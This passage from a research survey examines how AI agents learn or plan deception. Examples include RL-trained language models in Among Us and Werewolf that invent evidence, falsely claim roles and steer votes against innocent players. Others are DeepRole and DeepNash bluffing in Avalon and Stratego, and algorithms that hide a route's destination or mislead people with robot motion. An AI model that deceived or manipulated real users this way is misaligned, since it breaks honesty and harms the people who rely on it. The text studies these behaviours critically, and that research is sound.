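where each π is the probability that a soldier of that team would act this way in the stranger's position, and each P is the observer's current belief that the stranger belongs to that team.

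A blue soldier might meet five others, of which one is red, one green and three blue, so it starts by giving a stranger a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. Suppose the stranger walks up to a tree, which a green soldier would do half the time and a red or blue one 10% of the time. The denominator is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.18, so ρ is 0.1/0.18, or 0.56, and the probability that the stranger is red falls from 20% to 11%. The act is ambiguous because red soldiers sometimes walk up to trees too, but it lowers suspicion because green ones do so more often. If the stranger instead fires toward the general, which a red soldier might do half the time and the others 5% of the time, ρ is 3.6 and the probability rises from 20% to 71%.

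Aitchison and colleagues gave the red soldier a bonus of −log ρ for each action. With natural logarithms, the bonus is 0.59 for walking to the tree and −1.27 for firing at the general. If the observer already knows that the soldier is red, no action can fool it, so ρ is 1 and the bonus is zero. If the observer follows Bayes' rule exactly, the logarithms add up so that the total bonus depends only on how far its suspicion falls over the whole game, and a soldier who looks innocent and then just as guilty as before gains nothing overall.

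The red soldier can't see what blue believes, and the same shot reveals less if blue thinks the shooter hasn't noticed the general. A separate neural network therefore learned to predict the other agents' predictions about the soldier, using their actual predictions as training targets. This network only calculated the bonus, and the finished soldier acted without it.

### What the bonus changed

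Aitchison and colleagues trained agents in eight runs of 300 million interactions each. In four runs, the red soldier received the bonus, scaled to make up about a quarter of its reward. In the other four, no agent received it. The researchers then had agents from all the runs play one another.

| | Red without the bonus | Red with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 | 0.617 |
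| Red's average score | −8.71 | −7.21 |

They calculate that a blue soldier would have averaged 0.659 if it had ignored everything it saw and relied only on the team sizes. They conclude that the deceptive red soldiers left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. But the margin of error on blue's 0.617 is 0.08, so blue may have done no worse than it would have by relying on team sizes alone. The margins for the two groups also overlap.

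The gain in score is statistically clearer, though small. If no games had run out of time, the two scores would mean that red won about 6% of games without the bonus and 14% with it. Blue took longer to learn to beat the deceptive soldiers, but eventually did equally well against them.

Red soldiers without the bonus did not learn to hide their role. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful to red than they had expected or too difficult to learn. The higher scores with the bonus suggest it was too difficult to learn, since hiding seems to have helped red in the game itself. The game reward arrives mostly at the end, while the bonus immediately reflects whether an action looked suspicious.

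The green soldier learned to disguise its role, although nobody rewarded it for this. It behaved honestly early in training and became steadily more deceptive. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pose as green, so that looking green drew fire from blue. If they are right, the disguise lasted because it kept green alive, which makes it functional deception in the ordinary sense. A red soldier with the bonus benefits from misleading blue because the designer rewards it for doing so, and it might continue even if it lost more games as a result.

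### Hiding a role in order to win

In the board game Avalon, three of the five players belong to the Resistance and two are spies who know each other. Each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes on it in public. The members of an approved team then secretly choose whether the mission succeeds, and a single spy can make it fail. The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Resistance wins unless a spy called the Assassin can name Merlin, the one member of the Resistance who knows who the spies are. Merlin therefore has a reason to hide his role too.

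*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, a program that learned Avalon by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways the roles could have been dealt, updates them by Bayes' rule, and rules out any that contradict events. For example, if a mission of two players fails, at least one of them is a spy, which excludes three of the ten possible pairs of spies. If the other seven are equally likely, the chance that a given member of the mission is a spy rises from 40% to 57%, while for each player who stayed behind it falls to 29%. A spy can avoid this suspicion by letting the mission succeed, but that brings the Resistance one step closer to winning.

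DeepRole weighs such choices with a method called counterfactual regret minimization. It repeatedly works through possible continuations of the game and makes an action more likely if it would have led to a better result. The continuations take account of what each action would reveal, so exposing a role counts against an action whenever exposure leads to defeat. DeepRole therefore needed no separate reward for concealment, although it had far more help in discovering that concealment was useful than the red soldiers did.

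Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole in 2,189 games with people on a website. The program neither read nor wrote in the chat, so it could hide its role only through its proposals, votes and actions on missions. When the other four players were all DeepRole, it won 65.6% of the time as a spy, compared with 57.8% for people in its place. When the other four were human, it won 67.4% of the time as a spy, compared with 59.7% for a human, but it played only 43 such games, too few to establish a difference. Win rates also depend on many factors other than concealment.

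The most direct evidence of concealment comes from a game that a human player recorded with commentary. DeepRole, playing Merlin, kept voting against missions that contained no spies, which made it look as ignorant as its teammates. In another game, a human Merlin openly proposed teams without spies, and DeepRole, playing the Assassin, identified that player as Merlin. Serrino and colleagues chose these games to illustrate the program's skill, so the examples don't show how often it played this way.

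Agents can also learn concealment without searching through future moves. Kopparapu and colleagues designed a game in which four crewmates collect fuel while an impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. If another crewmate sees this happen, everyone immediately votes on whom to remove. The impostor earned points for freezing crewmates and for winning, but none for avoiding suspicion. In some runs it learned to freeze only crewmates that were alone, which kept the others from seeing it.

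The crewmates' ability to identify the impostor affected how the game developed. With a standard learning method, all ten runs ended with the impostor winning mostly by freezing everyone. When the agents also practised predicting one another's roles during training, the impostor dominated in only five runs. In three others the crewmates won mostly by voting, and in the remaining two they won mostly by collecting fuel.

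### Language models rewarded for changing minds

Language models are trained on text that contains a lot of human bluffing before they are trained to play games, so the game training may strengthen deception they have already learned.

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a text version of Among Us, in which an imposter kills crewmates and the survivors discuss whom to eject. After every message, the program asked each living crewmate how likely it was to vote for each player. A crewmate's reward for speaking was

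change in the sum of the crewmates' probabilities for the true imposter

If a crewmate's message raised the probabilities that three other crewmates assigned to the true imposter from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the speaker received the total increase, 0.6, as a reward. Imposters received the same reward with its sign reversed, in addition to the reward for winning. The imposters' reward for messages is close to the red soldier's bonus, except that it uses the listeners' actual beliefs instead of the deceiver's estimate of them.

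The imposters learned to imitate how crewmates talked and to respond to accusations by accusing someone else. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, and sometimes helped to eject an innocent player. Even so, after several rounds in which each side trained against the other, crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games in the standard setting. Sarkar and colleagues describe the imposters' tactics from transcripts but don't count how often they were used. They also didn't train any imposters with a reward for winning alone, so the effect of the belief reward on deception is unknown.

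Crewmates also lied, making up evidence against the real imposter, because their reward depended on whether listeners suspected the right player, regardless of whether the message was true. In early versions, they also learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. This worked until Sarkar and colleagues added a crewmate that did not learn and so kept talking.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained a model to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf. The Minion knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf does. The model chose an innocent player to accuse, and its reward rose as the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The table gives the improvement between the first and last 20 training steps.

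| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Werewolf team's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7% | +48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8% | +16.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8% | +5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2% | +6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1% | +4.1% |

Every vote the Minion gained this way was a mistake for the village, and the werewolf's team won more often as a result. The other players were language models that did not learn during training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Minion may have persuaded them through confidence, repetition or some quirk of those particular models.

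### Language models rewarded for winning

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding wins alone in six games, with unreliable results. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 during training and then fell to 0.38. When they kept the model in a single role in Avalon, it showed no clear improvement as an ordinary spy but did improve as the Assassin. As the Assassin, it came to give short, agreeable answers until it was time to name Merlin. Zhang and colleagues think it simply learned that little it said before the final guess affected the result, though the behaviour could look like lying low.

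In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had more success in Werewolf with one model that played every role. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1, and the losers received 0. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves falsely claimed to be valuable villagers, such as the Seer, whose reports the others rely on. They also steered votes toward innocent players and vouched for one another.

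| Behaviour | Werewolves that survived | Werewolves eliminated earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed their identity | 59% | 35% |
| Manipulated votes | 43% | 26% |
| Supported other werewolves | 41% | 32% |

These figures link deception to survival but don't compare the model before and after training, so they can't show how much of the deception came from the reward. The model had already trained on games between human experts, who bluff. Players eliminated early also kept only three quarters of their reward, which gave werewolves a modest incentive, besides winning, to avoid suspicion.

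One side always wins a game of Werewolf, even if everyone talks nonsense, so rewarding wins can reinforce nonsense. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 check each message and withheld credit from any that were unnatural or poorly reasoned. Training without such safeguards soon broke down.

Models that have only been told the rules seem to deceive more cautiously than models trained to play. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2, which had not been trained on the game. Of the messages they classed as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, and neither kind was reliably linked to winning. The imposters trained by Sarkar and colleagues made bolder accusations, but part of the difference may come from the choice of model and how the researchers classified messages.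 Sarkar and colleagues also saw the same tactics, to a lesser degree, in the model they started from.

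## Feints and concealment in competitive games

A goalkeeper who waits for the ball to leave the kicker's foot will often be too late, so it is better to watch the kicker's body and move early. The kicker can exploit this by starting toward one side and shooting at the other. This is a feint, the visible start of one action, made to draw a response that helps a different action succeed.

Agents could learn to feint without anyone programming them to. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, often including older ones. If an attacker always strikes on the side it first leans toward, the defender learns to react to the lean. Attacks in which the attacker happens to lean away from the side it strikes then succeed more often, and reward makes them more common. Similarly, the feeding robots evolved to follow the blue light before any sender could have gained by misusing it.

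### How often to feint

Suppose an attacker can strike on the side it first moves toward (a direct attack) or switch sides at the last moment (a feint). The defender can commit to the side of the first movement or wait. The table gives the attacker's chance of scoring.

| | Defender commits | Defender waits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 30% | 50% |
| Feint | 80% | 20% |

A defender that waits reacts late to a direct attack, but it is well placed against a feint, which has cost the attacker time.

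Let f be the share of attacks that are feints. The defender has no reason to prefer committing to waiting when both concede equally often:

30(1 − f) + 80f = 50(1 − f) + 20f, so f = 0.25

By the same method, the attacker is indifferent when the defender commits 37.5% of the time. The attacker then scores on 42.5% of its attacks, whether it feints or not. If it feints more or less often than one time in four, a defender that notices can hold it to less:

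| Share of feints | Score if the defender commits | Score if the defender waits | Defender's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 50% | Commit |
| 10% | 35% | 47% | Commit |
| 25% | 42.5% | 42.5% | Either |
| 50% | 55% | 35% | Wait |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | Wait |

An attacker that always feints does worse than one that never feints. But feints help direct attacks, which score 30% of the time against a defender that always commits and 42.5% of the time against one that has learned to be wary. Counting only the goals that follow a feint would therefore miss most of the benefit of feinting.

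The attacker's best feint frequency, f, depends on how much committing helps or hurts the defender. Committing lowers the attacker's chance of scoring by 20 percentage points on a direct attack and raises it by 60 on a feint, so f is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. If a feint against a committed defender scored 95% of the time instead of 80%, the attacker should feint slightly less often, 21% of the time, because the defender would have more reason to wait.

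### What a feint costs

When one side can gain only what the other loses, receivers do best to ignore messages that require no sacrifice to send, as Noukhovitch and colleagues' agents learned to do. Feints can survive in the same kind of conflict because the attacker sacrifices something to make them. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models an attacker who divides one unit of force between two targets. The defender, who also has one unit, receives a report of which target faces the larger force. The report can be wrong, but it is more likely to be right when the split is more uneven.

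Suppose an attacker and a defender each divide one unit of force between two targets. The attacker cares about only one target, and its payoff is its own force there minus the defender's. If the defender's report is almost uninformative, a tiny diversion is enough to confuse the defender, who splits its force evenly. The attacker sends nearly all its force to the real target, for a payoff of about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

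An accurate report makes small diversions useless. Large ones also fail if they are predictable, because the defender guards the target that the report doesn't indicate. The attacker therefore has to alternate unpredictably between sending everything to the real target and sending slightly more than half to the decoy. The defender's best reply is to put three quarters of its force at the target the report indicates. The attacker then earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 from the full attack and about 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 from the feint.

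Between these extremes is a case where the chance of a report naming a target equals the share of force sent there, and the attacker earns nothing. Improving surveillance beyond that point helps the attacker, who can then produce a false report by diverting less force. If the model carries over to simulated athletes, which usually observe each other's bodies exactly, they should sometimes make large feints rather than constantly make small ones.

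### Telling a feint from a change of mind

A kicker that starts right and shoots left may have feinted. It may also have meant to shoot right and switched when the defender covered that side, or it may have been adjusting its feet. To count as a feint, the early movement has to draw a response from the defender, the response has to raise the kicker's chance of scoring, and the kicker has to have learned the movement for that reason. In a simulation, an experimenter can check all of this:

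1. **Hide the movement.** Feed the defender false observations in which the kicker runs straight up to the ball. If the kicker scores 60% of the time normally and 45% when the defender can't see the movement, the defender's response is worth 15 points to it.
2. **Hold the defender still.** A kicker that planned to switch sides will probably do so anyway, while one that was only reacting will carry on to the right. This test can miss a skilled feint, because a kicker may wait to see whether the defender has taken the bait.
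3. **Retrain the kicker against a defender that never sees the movement.** If misleading the defender was the movement's only use, it should disappear.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses the idea behind the third test to prevent deception. In the paper's war game, a player trained as if its actions could not influence the opponent's decision does not learn to deceive.

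### Simulated wrestlers and penalty kickers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies with jointed limbs to compete in pairs. In the sumo task, an agent earned 1,000 points for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. In the penalty task, the kicker earned 1,000 for a goal and the defender 1,000 for a save, with up to 1,000 more for touching the ball and staying upright. Early in training, the agents also earned points for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, but they never earned points for faking.

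Bansal and colleagues report that the kicker learned to move quickly left and right near the ball "to fool the defender", and that one sumo wrestler tried to fool a charging opponent by stepping aside at the edge of the ring. They base both descriptions on watching the agents.

The sumo move was probably a dodge rather than a feint. A heavy wrestler that is already charging may be unable to stop even if it expects its opponent to step aside, so the move can work without giving a false impression. It would be a feint if the dodging wrestler had stood at the edge to invite the charge, but nothing in the description suggests that.

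The kicker is a better candidate for feinting, because the defender learned to move in response to the kicker's motion, so a false start could have drawn it the wrong way. But Bansal and colleagues don't report how often the kicker scored with and without the side-to-side movement, and the kicker may have been lining up its feet with the ball, whose position varied. Different training runs also produced somewhat different behaviour. The researchers published the trained agents and code, so others could still hide the movement from the defender and compare the scores.

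An agent that learns tricks specific to one opponent can do poorly against others. In one experiment, humanoid wrestlers trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of later matches against differently trained rivals, while those trained against versions drawn from the more recent half of training won 63%. Varied opponents make it harder for an agent to rely on one defender's habits, so a feint learned this way is more likely to exploit something defenders generally do.

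Some opponents win with behaviour that resembles feinting but is not feinting. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained new opponents against agents from Bansal and colleagues' tasks, with those agents' learning turned off. In one task, a blocker must stop a runner from getting past. The new blocker collapsed on the ground without touching the runner, and the runner often fell over too. The runner did much better when it could not see the blocker's actual position.

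Hiding the blocker's movements helps the runner, but hiding a feint would also help a defender, so that test alone can't separate the two cases. They differ in how the victim responds. A defender that dives to the right after a false start is responding appropriately to a shot going right, whereas the runner falls over, which isn't an appropriate response to any plan the blocker might have had. The blocker disrupted the runner's neural network with unfamiliar observations, so the case fails Searcy and Nowicki's second condition for deception.

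### AlphaStar's reported feints

The best-known claim about feinting concerns AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players see only the parts of the map near their own units. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), AlphaStar's game data show that it learned to send forces to an area as a distraction, without intending to attack there. The survey's source is a 2019 article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, and it names no particular game or player's analysis. Another survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), adds that AlphaStar showed false troop positions while hiding its real offensive, and cites DeepMind researchers for this claim.

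DeepMind's accounts give little evidence that AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, used feints. *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the program's first wins over professionals, describes early rushes, overbuilt economies and the sacrifice of two units to disrupt an opponent's workers, but no feints. It also quotes Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who lost to AlphaStar 5–0, as saying he had realised how much his own gameplay relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. The main text of the full scientific report, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), doesn't mention feints either.

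AlphaStar may have feinted in StarCraft II. Its opponents had to infer its plans from the few units they could see, and it trained in a league that included agents trained only to exploit its weaknesses. But an army that advances and then turns back could also be scouting or retreating from a strong defence.

Even if AlphaStar did feint, it might not have invented the tactic. It first learned to imitate human games, and later training penalised it for straying too far from human play. In a simplified comparison, Vinyals and colleagues found that agents without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that used it fully. Human players feint, so AlphaStar could have copied the tactic and kept it because it helped to win games. Comparing the finished program with the version trained only to imitate people would show whether reward made feints more common.

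AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, most of whom it never played. The 2023 survey also says deception contributed to this result, which it misreports as defeating 99.8% of active players, but a rating can't measure how much any one tactic contributed. DeepMind published the replays of AlphaStar's matches against MaNa and another professional, so an analyst could at least look for possible feints and check how the opponents responded.

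### Bluffs and hidden pieces in Stratego

More specific evidence comes from Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Each player sees where the other's pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces fight, both players learn their identities and the weaker piece leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the strongest, the 10, if it attacks.

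Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built DeepNash, which learned entirely through self-play. It had no human games to imitate and kept no explicit estimate of what the opponent's hidden pieces were. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon, and Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from those games:

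| What DeepNash did | How the human apparently read it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chased an 8 with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces | As the 10 | The human attacked with the Spy and lost it |
| Moved its unrevealed 10 | As a weaker piece pretending to be strong | The human attacked with an 8 and lost it |
| Brought a Scout close to the human's 10 | As the Spy | DeepNash's 7 captured a 5 a few moves later |

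DeepNash also gave up material advantages to keep its pieces hidden. In one position its 9 could have captured a 6, but it assigned that move zero probability, probably because the fight would have revealed the 9. In another game it had lost a 7 and an 8, but its opponent had revealed a 10, a 9, an 8 and two 7s. DeepNash valued the position at 0.403 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), or about a 70% chance of winning, and it went on to win.

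A program can learn to bluff like this without a separate reward for deceiving. If only strong pieces gave chase, opponents would know that any pursuer was strong. Suppose an 8 chased by an unknown piece can flee, which leaves the score unchanged, or fight. Fighting gains 1 point if the pursuer is a Scout and loses 4 if it is a 9 or a 10. Fighting is worthwhile only if more than 80% of pursuers are Scouts, so a player could bluff quite often before opponents had reason to stop fleeing.

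These examples are better evidence than the kicker's movements because the human's response and its consequences are on record. However, Perolat and colleagues chose them as illustrations and give no count of similar moves that failed. Their account of what the human believed is an interpretation, and they note that they use words such as "deception" because a human observer might naturally describe the play that way. DeepMind told other researchers who asked for a match against DeepNash that the code no longer worked, so nobody can now replay the positions with it to see how regularly it made such moves.

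Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built a stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), they report that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that he was facing a program that would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to find its weaknesses. By contrast, DeepNash's opponents on Gravon did not know they were playing a program, and Sokota and colleagues judge that they were far below the top level. DeepNash's bluffs may therefore have worked on people who were easier to fool.

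Players who studied Ataraxos's games found its pieces harder to identify from their movements than a human's. Ataraxos made some common bluffs less often than people do, but tried others that people consider too risky. Its starting arrangements were also less predictable, with the flag enclosed by bombs only about two thirds of the time.

Some of this unpredictability may come from the training method rather than from any advantage in hiding information. Training rewarded varied arrangements and pushed move choices toward randomness, though this push weakened as training went on. The observations about bluffing are also impressions not backed by counts, but others could check them because Sokota and colleagues have released the code and the records of all 20 games.

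Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move by estimating its opponent's hidden pieces and playing out possible continuations. Search helps, but it isn't essential for strong play in a game of bluff. In Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces a side in which good play requires more bluffing, Ataraxos won series against three of the four top-ranked players without search. It beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws without search, and by 31 to 14 with 5 draws with it.

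Playing well in a game with hidden information isn't by itself evidence of bluffing. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online war game in which players can't see the whole map. The agent was rewarded only for winning, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An agent could win by these margins through better planning or faster expansion alone. Bluffs by poker programs are easier to recognise, because anyone who knows the cards can see when a program bets heavily on a weak hand.

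### Attackers built to mislead

Some researchers build deception into the attacker and study how defenders cope. In the Deceptive Invasion Game, from *Multi-Excitation Projective Simulation with a Many-Body Physics Inspired Inductive Bias* (2024), an attacker signals to the defender what it will do but can then do something else. Defenders with two different learning designs both reached the best possible defence, one faster than the other. The attacker did not learn in return, so the game tests whether a defender can decode a misleading attacker but not whether an attacker could keep deceiving a defender.

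*A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) models a pursuit game in which both sides hide information. The evader tries to reach one of several targets without revealing which, while the pursuer conceals how well it can manoeuvre. A false first impression had much less effect when the pursuer used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs as it watched the evader move. Better manoeuvrability improved the pursuer's performance but made little difference to how well the deception worked.

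A clumsy pursuer could benefit from counter-deception by posing as an agile one, but an agile pursuer did not benefit by posing as clumsy. The researchers calculated the players' strategies from a model, so this is evidence about which disguises are worth adopting, not about whether they would emerge through training.

### Robots that box, fence and play table tennis

Physical robots now compete in sports where people often feint, but there appears to be no well-documented case of a robot learning to feint in football, fencing, boxing or table tennis. The nearest work on fencing, *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023), simulates a bout between an attacker and a protector with seven-jointed arms. The protector scores only by touching the attacker inside the target area. The attacker could feint by drawing the protector's arm to one side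 and striking on the other.

The same rule could produce false positives. The researchers warn that an attacker may learn to stop attacking to avoid penalties. An arm that starts forward and pulls back might therefore be avoiding a touch rather than preparing a second strike.

Two 2026 projects involve humanoid robots, *From Hitter to Player* in table tennis and *RoboStriker* in boxing. In both, a higher level of control chooses the strategy and a lower level carries out the movements, which could make feints easier to identify. If the higher level had already selected a left-hand punch when the right arm began to move, the right arm's movement was not an abandoned punch. An experimenter would still have to show that the opponent reacted to that movement and that the reaction helped the left-hand punch land.

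## Planning a route that hides its destination

A travelling agent can hide its destination for most of the journey by taking a route that fits another destination at least as well. In this research, the deception was designed and did not arise from selection or reward. Researchers gave the agents a true goal, one or more decoy goals and a model of the observer, and wrote programs that calculate a misleading route.

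Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, give the example of a convoy taking a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An enemy is watching, and will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The convoy needs a route that delays that moment as long as possible.

### How an observer infers a goal

Goal recognition is working out an agent's destination or aim from its actions. Many methods assume that agents travel efficiently, so an agent whose path so far would be a long detour on the way to the airport is probably going somewhere else.

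Masters and Sardina compare how far the agent has come toward each candidate goal:

costdif(s, g, n) = optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

Here s is the start, g a candidate goal, n the agent's current location, and optc the cost of the lowest-cost route between two places. The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most probable. Suppose an agent starts 3 steps from a café and 14 from a station. Four steps later, it is 7 from the café and 10 from the station. The café is still closer, but its cost difference is +4 and the station's is −4, so the agent is more likely to be going to the station.

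The path an agent took to its current location doesn't affect how likely each goal looks relative to the others, because the distance already travelled is the same for every goal. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), by the same researchers, proved this. It started from an older formula that compares the shortest route through the places where the agent was seen with the shortest route that avoids them. In tests on game maps, dropping the second calculation gave the same probabilities in less than a quarter of the time. Ignoring the path as well can change the probabilities, but not the order of the goals. A planner can therefore work out in advance which goal an observer will favour at every point on the map.

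### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina distinguish two strategies. Simulation, or "showing the false", makes a decoy look more likely than the true goal. Dissimulation, or "hiding the real", keeps the true goal from standing out. The two correspond roughly to falsifying and withholding.

In their terms, a step is truthful if it leaves the true goal more probable than every other candidate. Any other step is deceptive, including one that leaves a tie. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on a route, after which the true goal remains the most probable until the agent arrives.

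Suppose each step takes an agent one square up, down, left or right on a grid. It starts at (0,0), its true goal is (10,4), and the decoy is at (4,10). Both goals are 14 steps from the start, so the observer only has to compare the remaining distances.

| Location | Steps taken | Steps to true goal | Steps to decoy | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 14 | 14 | Neither |
| (4,4) | 8 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
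| **Direct route** | | | | |
| (5,4) | 9 | 5 | 7 | True goal |
| (10,4) | 14 | 0 | 12 | True goal |
| **Detour** | | | | |
| (4,5) | 9 | 7 | 5 | Decoy |
| (5,5) | 10 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| (5,6) | 11 | 7 | 5 | Decoy |
| (6,6) | 12 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| (6,7) | 13 | 7 | 5 | Decoy |
| (7,7) | 14 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| (10,4) | 20 | 0 | 12 | True goal |

The first 8 steps of the direct route bring the agent equally close to both goals, so they don't reveal which goal is the true one. They add no distance, because (4,4) lies on a shortest route to the true goal. An ordinary route planner could easily choose a different route, since only 70 of the 1,001 shortest routes pass through (4,4). A route that starts along the bottom edge reveals the true goal on its fifth step.

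On the detour, the agent continues to (7,7), stepping up before right each time. This keeps the observer undecided or wrong for 14 steps instead of 8 and makes the whole route 20 steps long. The steps from (4,4) to (7,7) bring the agent no closer to its goal, which is 6 steps from both points.

Masters and Sardina judge a route by how close it gets to the goal while still deceptive. Their measure, path completion, is the shortest distance from the start to the goal minus the distance remaining at the last deceptive point. Both routes here score 14 − 6 = 8, so by this measure the detour gains nothing. It could still be worth taking if the observer had to commit to a guess after, say, 12 steps.

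### How close an agent can get

The agent can't get closer than 6 steps on this grid without giving itself away. Let a be the distance from the start to the true goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. Somewhere on a shortest route between the goals, the observer's preference switches from one to the other. If that point is β steps from the true goal, it is c − β from the decoy. The cost differences are equal there:

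β − a = (c − β) − b, so β = (c + a − b) / 2

With a = 14, b = 14 and c = 12, β is 6. Masters and Sardina call this distance the radius of maximum probability. Every step within it is truthful. On maps where no location lies exactly at the switching point, the formula gives a lower limit.

The radius depends on where the decoy is:

| Decoy | b | c | Radius around the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,6), just past the true goal | 16 | 2 | 0 |
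| (10,−4) | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| (4,10) | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| (−10,−4), in the opposite direction | 14 | 28 | 14 |

If the decoy is just past the true goal, the observer learns the true goal only when the agent stops there. If the decoy is in the opposite direction, the agent can't get any closer to its goal without revealing it. When there are several decoys, the one that gives the smallest radius determines how close the agent can get before revealing its goal.

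### What deception added to the route

Masters and Sardina tested four strategies on 50 problems from two game maps, each with three decoys at random locations. They compared the resulting routes with the shortest route found by A*, a standard search algorithm. The table gives the percentage of routes that were deceptive at different points on the way to the radius.

| Strategy | Average route cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 90% | 99% |
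|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 78 | 40 | 22 | 12 |
| Go to a decoy first | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Go straight to a deceptive point on the radius | 245.2 | 92 | 76 | 62 | 74 |
| The same, favouring the decoy's side | 245.6 | 90 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| The same, avoiding every truthful location | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Going to a decoy first made the route 74% longer than the shortest one. Avoiding truthful locations was just as deceptive and made the route only 15% longer. That route took about 700 times as long to compute as one going straight to the radius, mostly because the program calculated the probabilities as it searched. Preparing a map of the probabilities in advance would remove most of the difference.

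The perfect scores come from an observer that used the type of goal recognition the planner had assumed, so excluding every location where this observer would favour the true goal is bound to fool it. A person might be harder to fool. On the grid, an agent that went to the decoy first would take 26 steps. A person would rule out the decoy when the agent reached it and kept going, 12 steps before the end, but the formula would not favour the true goal until the last 6 steps.

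### Robot motion that misled people

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) tested deceptive movement on people. Their model also assumes that an observer expects efficiency, so the less efficient a motion would be for reaching a goal, the lower the probability it assigns to that goal. The program starts with the most direct motion and repeatedly bends it to lower the true goal's probability, summed over the whole movement.

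In an online study, 120 people watched a robot arm with seven joints reach for one of two bottles. Each person saw the movement up to one of three points and guessed which bottle was the target. The deceptive motion misled people significantly more than the direct one. Some viewers explained away the arm's turn toward the true goal, for example by saying that the robot was getting the correct angle to grasp the other bottle.

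Another study compared three strategies using a disc moving on a screen. Exaggerating the movement toward a decoy misled people most, followed by staying ambiguous and then switching back and forth between the goals. Many people were sure the ambiguous disc was heading for one goal when it was moving straight up the middle.

Near the end of the program's exaggerated path for the disc, 65% of viewers guessed the goal correctly. One of the study's volunteers drew a path that hovered around the decoy before leaving, a strategy the program didn't find, and it misled people for longer.

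Twelve people also played a game in which they had to grab the bottle the robot was reaching for. After two honest practice rounds, the robot deceived them. Seven thought the deception was intentional, and five blamed the robot's mechanics or a programmer. On average, the players then rated the robot as a better adversary but trusted it less.

### Hiding a plan

Actions other than movement can also reveal a goal. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, treat hiding a goal from an adversary and making it clear to a teammate as related planning problems. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), they combine the two, so that an agent informs its friends of its goal while keeping its enemies uncertain about it. The agent needs to know what each side can observe and what each already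 knows. It could, for instance, reveal its goal through an action that only its friends can see.

In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) tested deceptive plans on three kinds of problem: moving through a grid with locked cells, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and delivering packages by truck and plane. Some of their methods use landmarks, which any plan for a goal must achieve, such as picking up the key to a locked cell. An agent can mislead an observer by first achieving the landmarks of a decoy goal.

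They tested each method on ten problems of each kind, with three candidate goals per problem. One of the two automated observers used landmarks. The table gives the share of the plan during which each observer failed to rank the true goal first.

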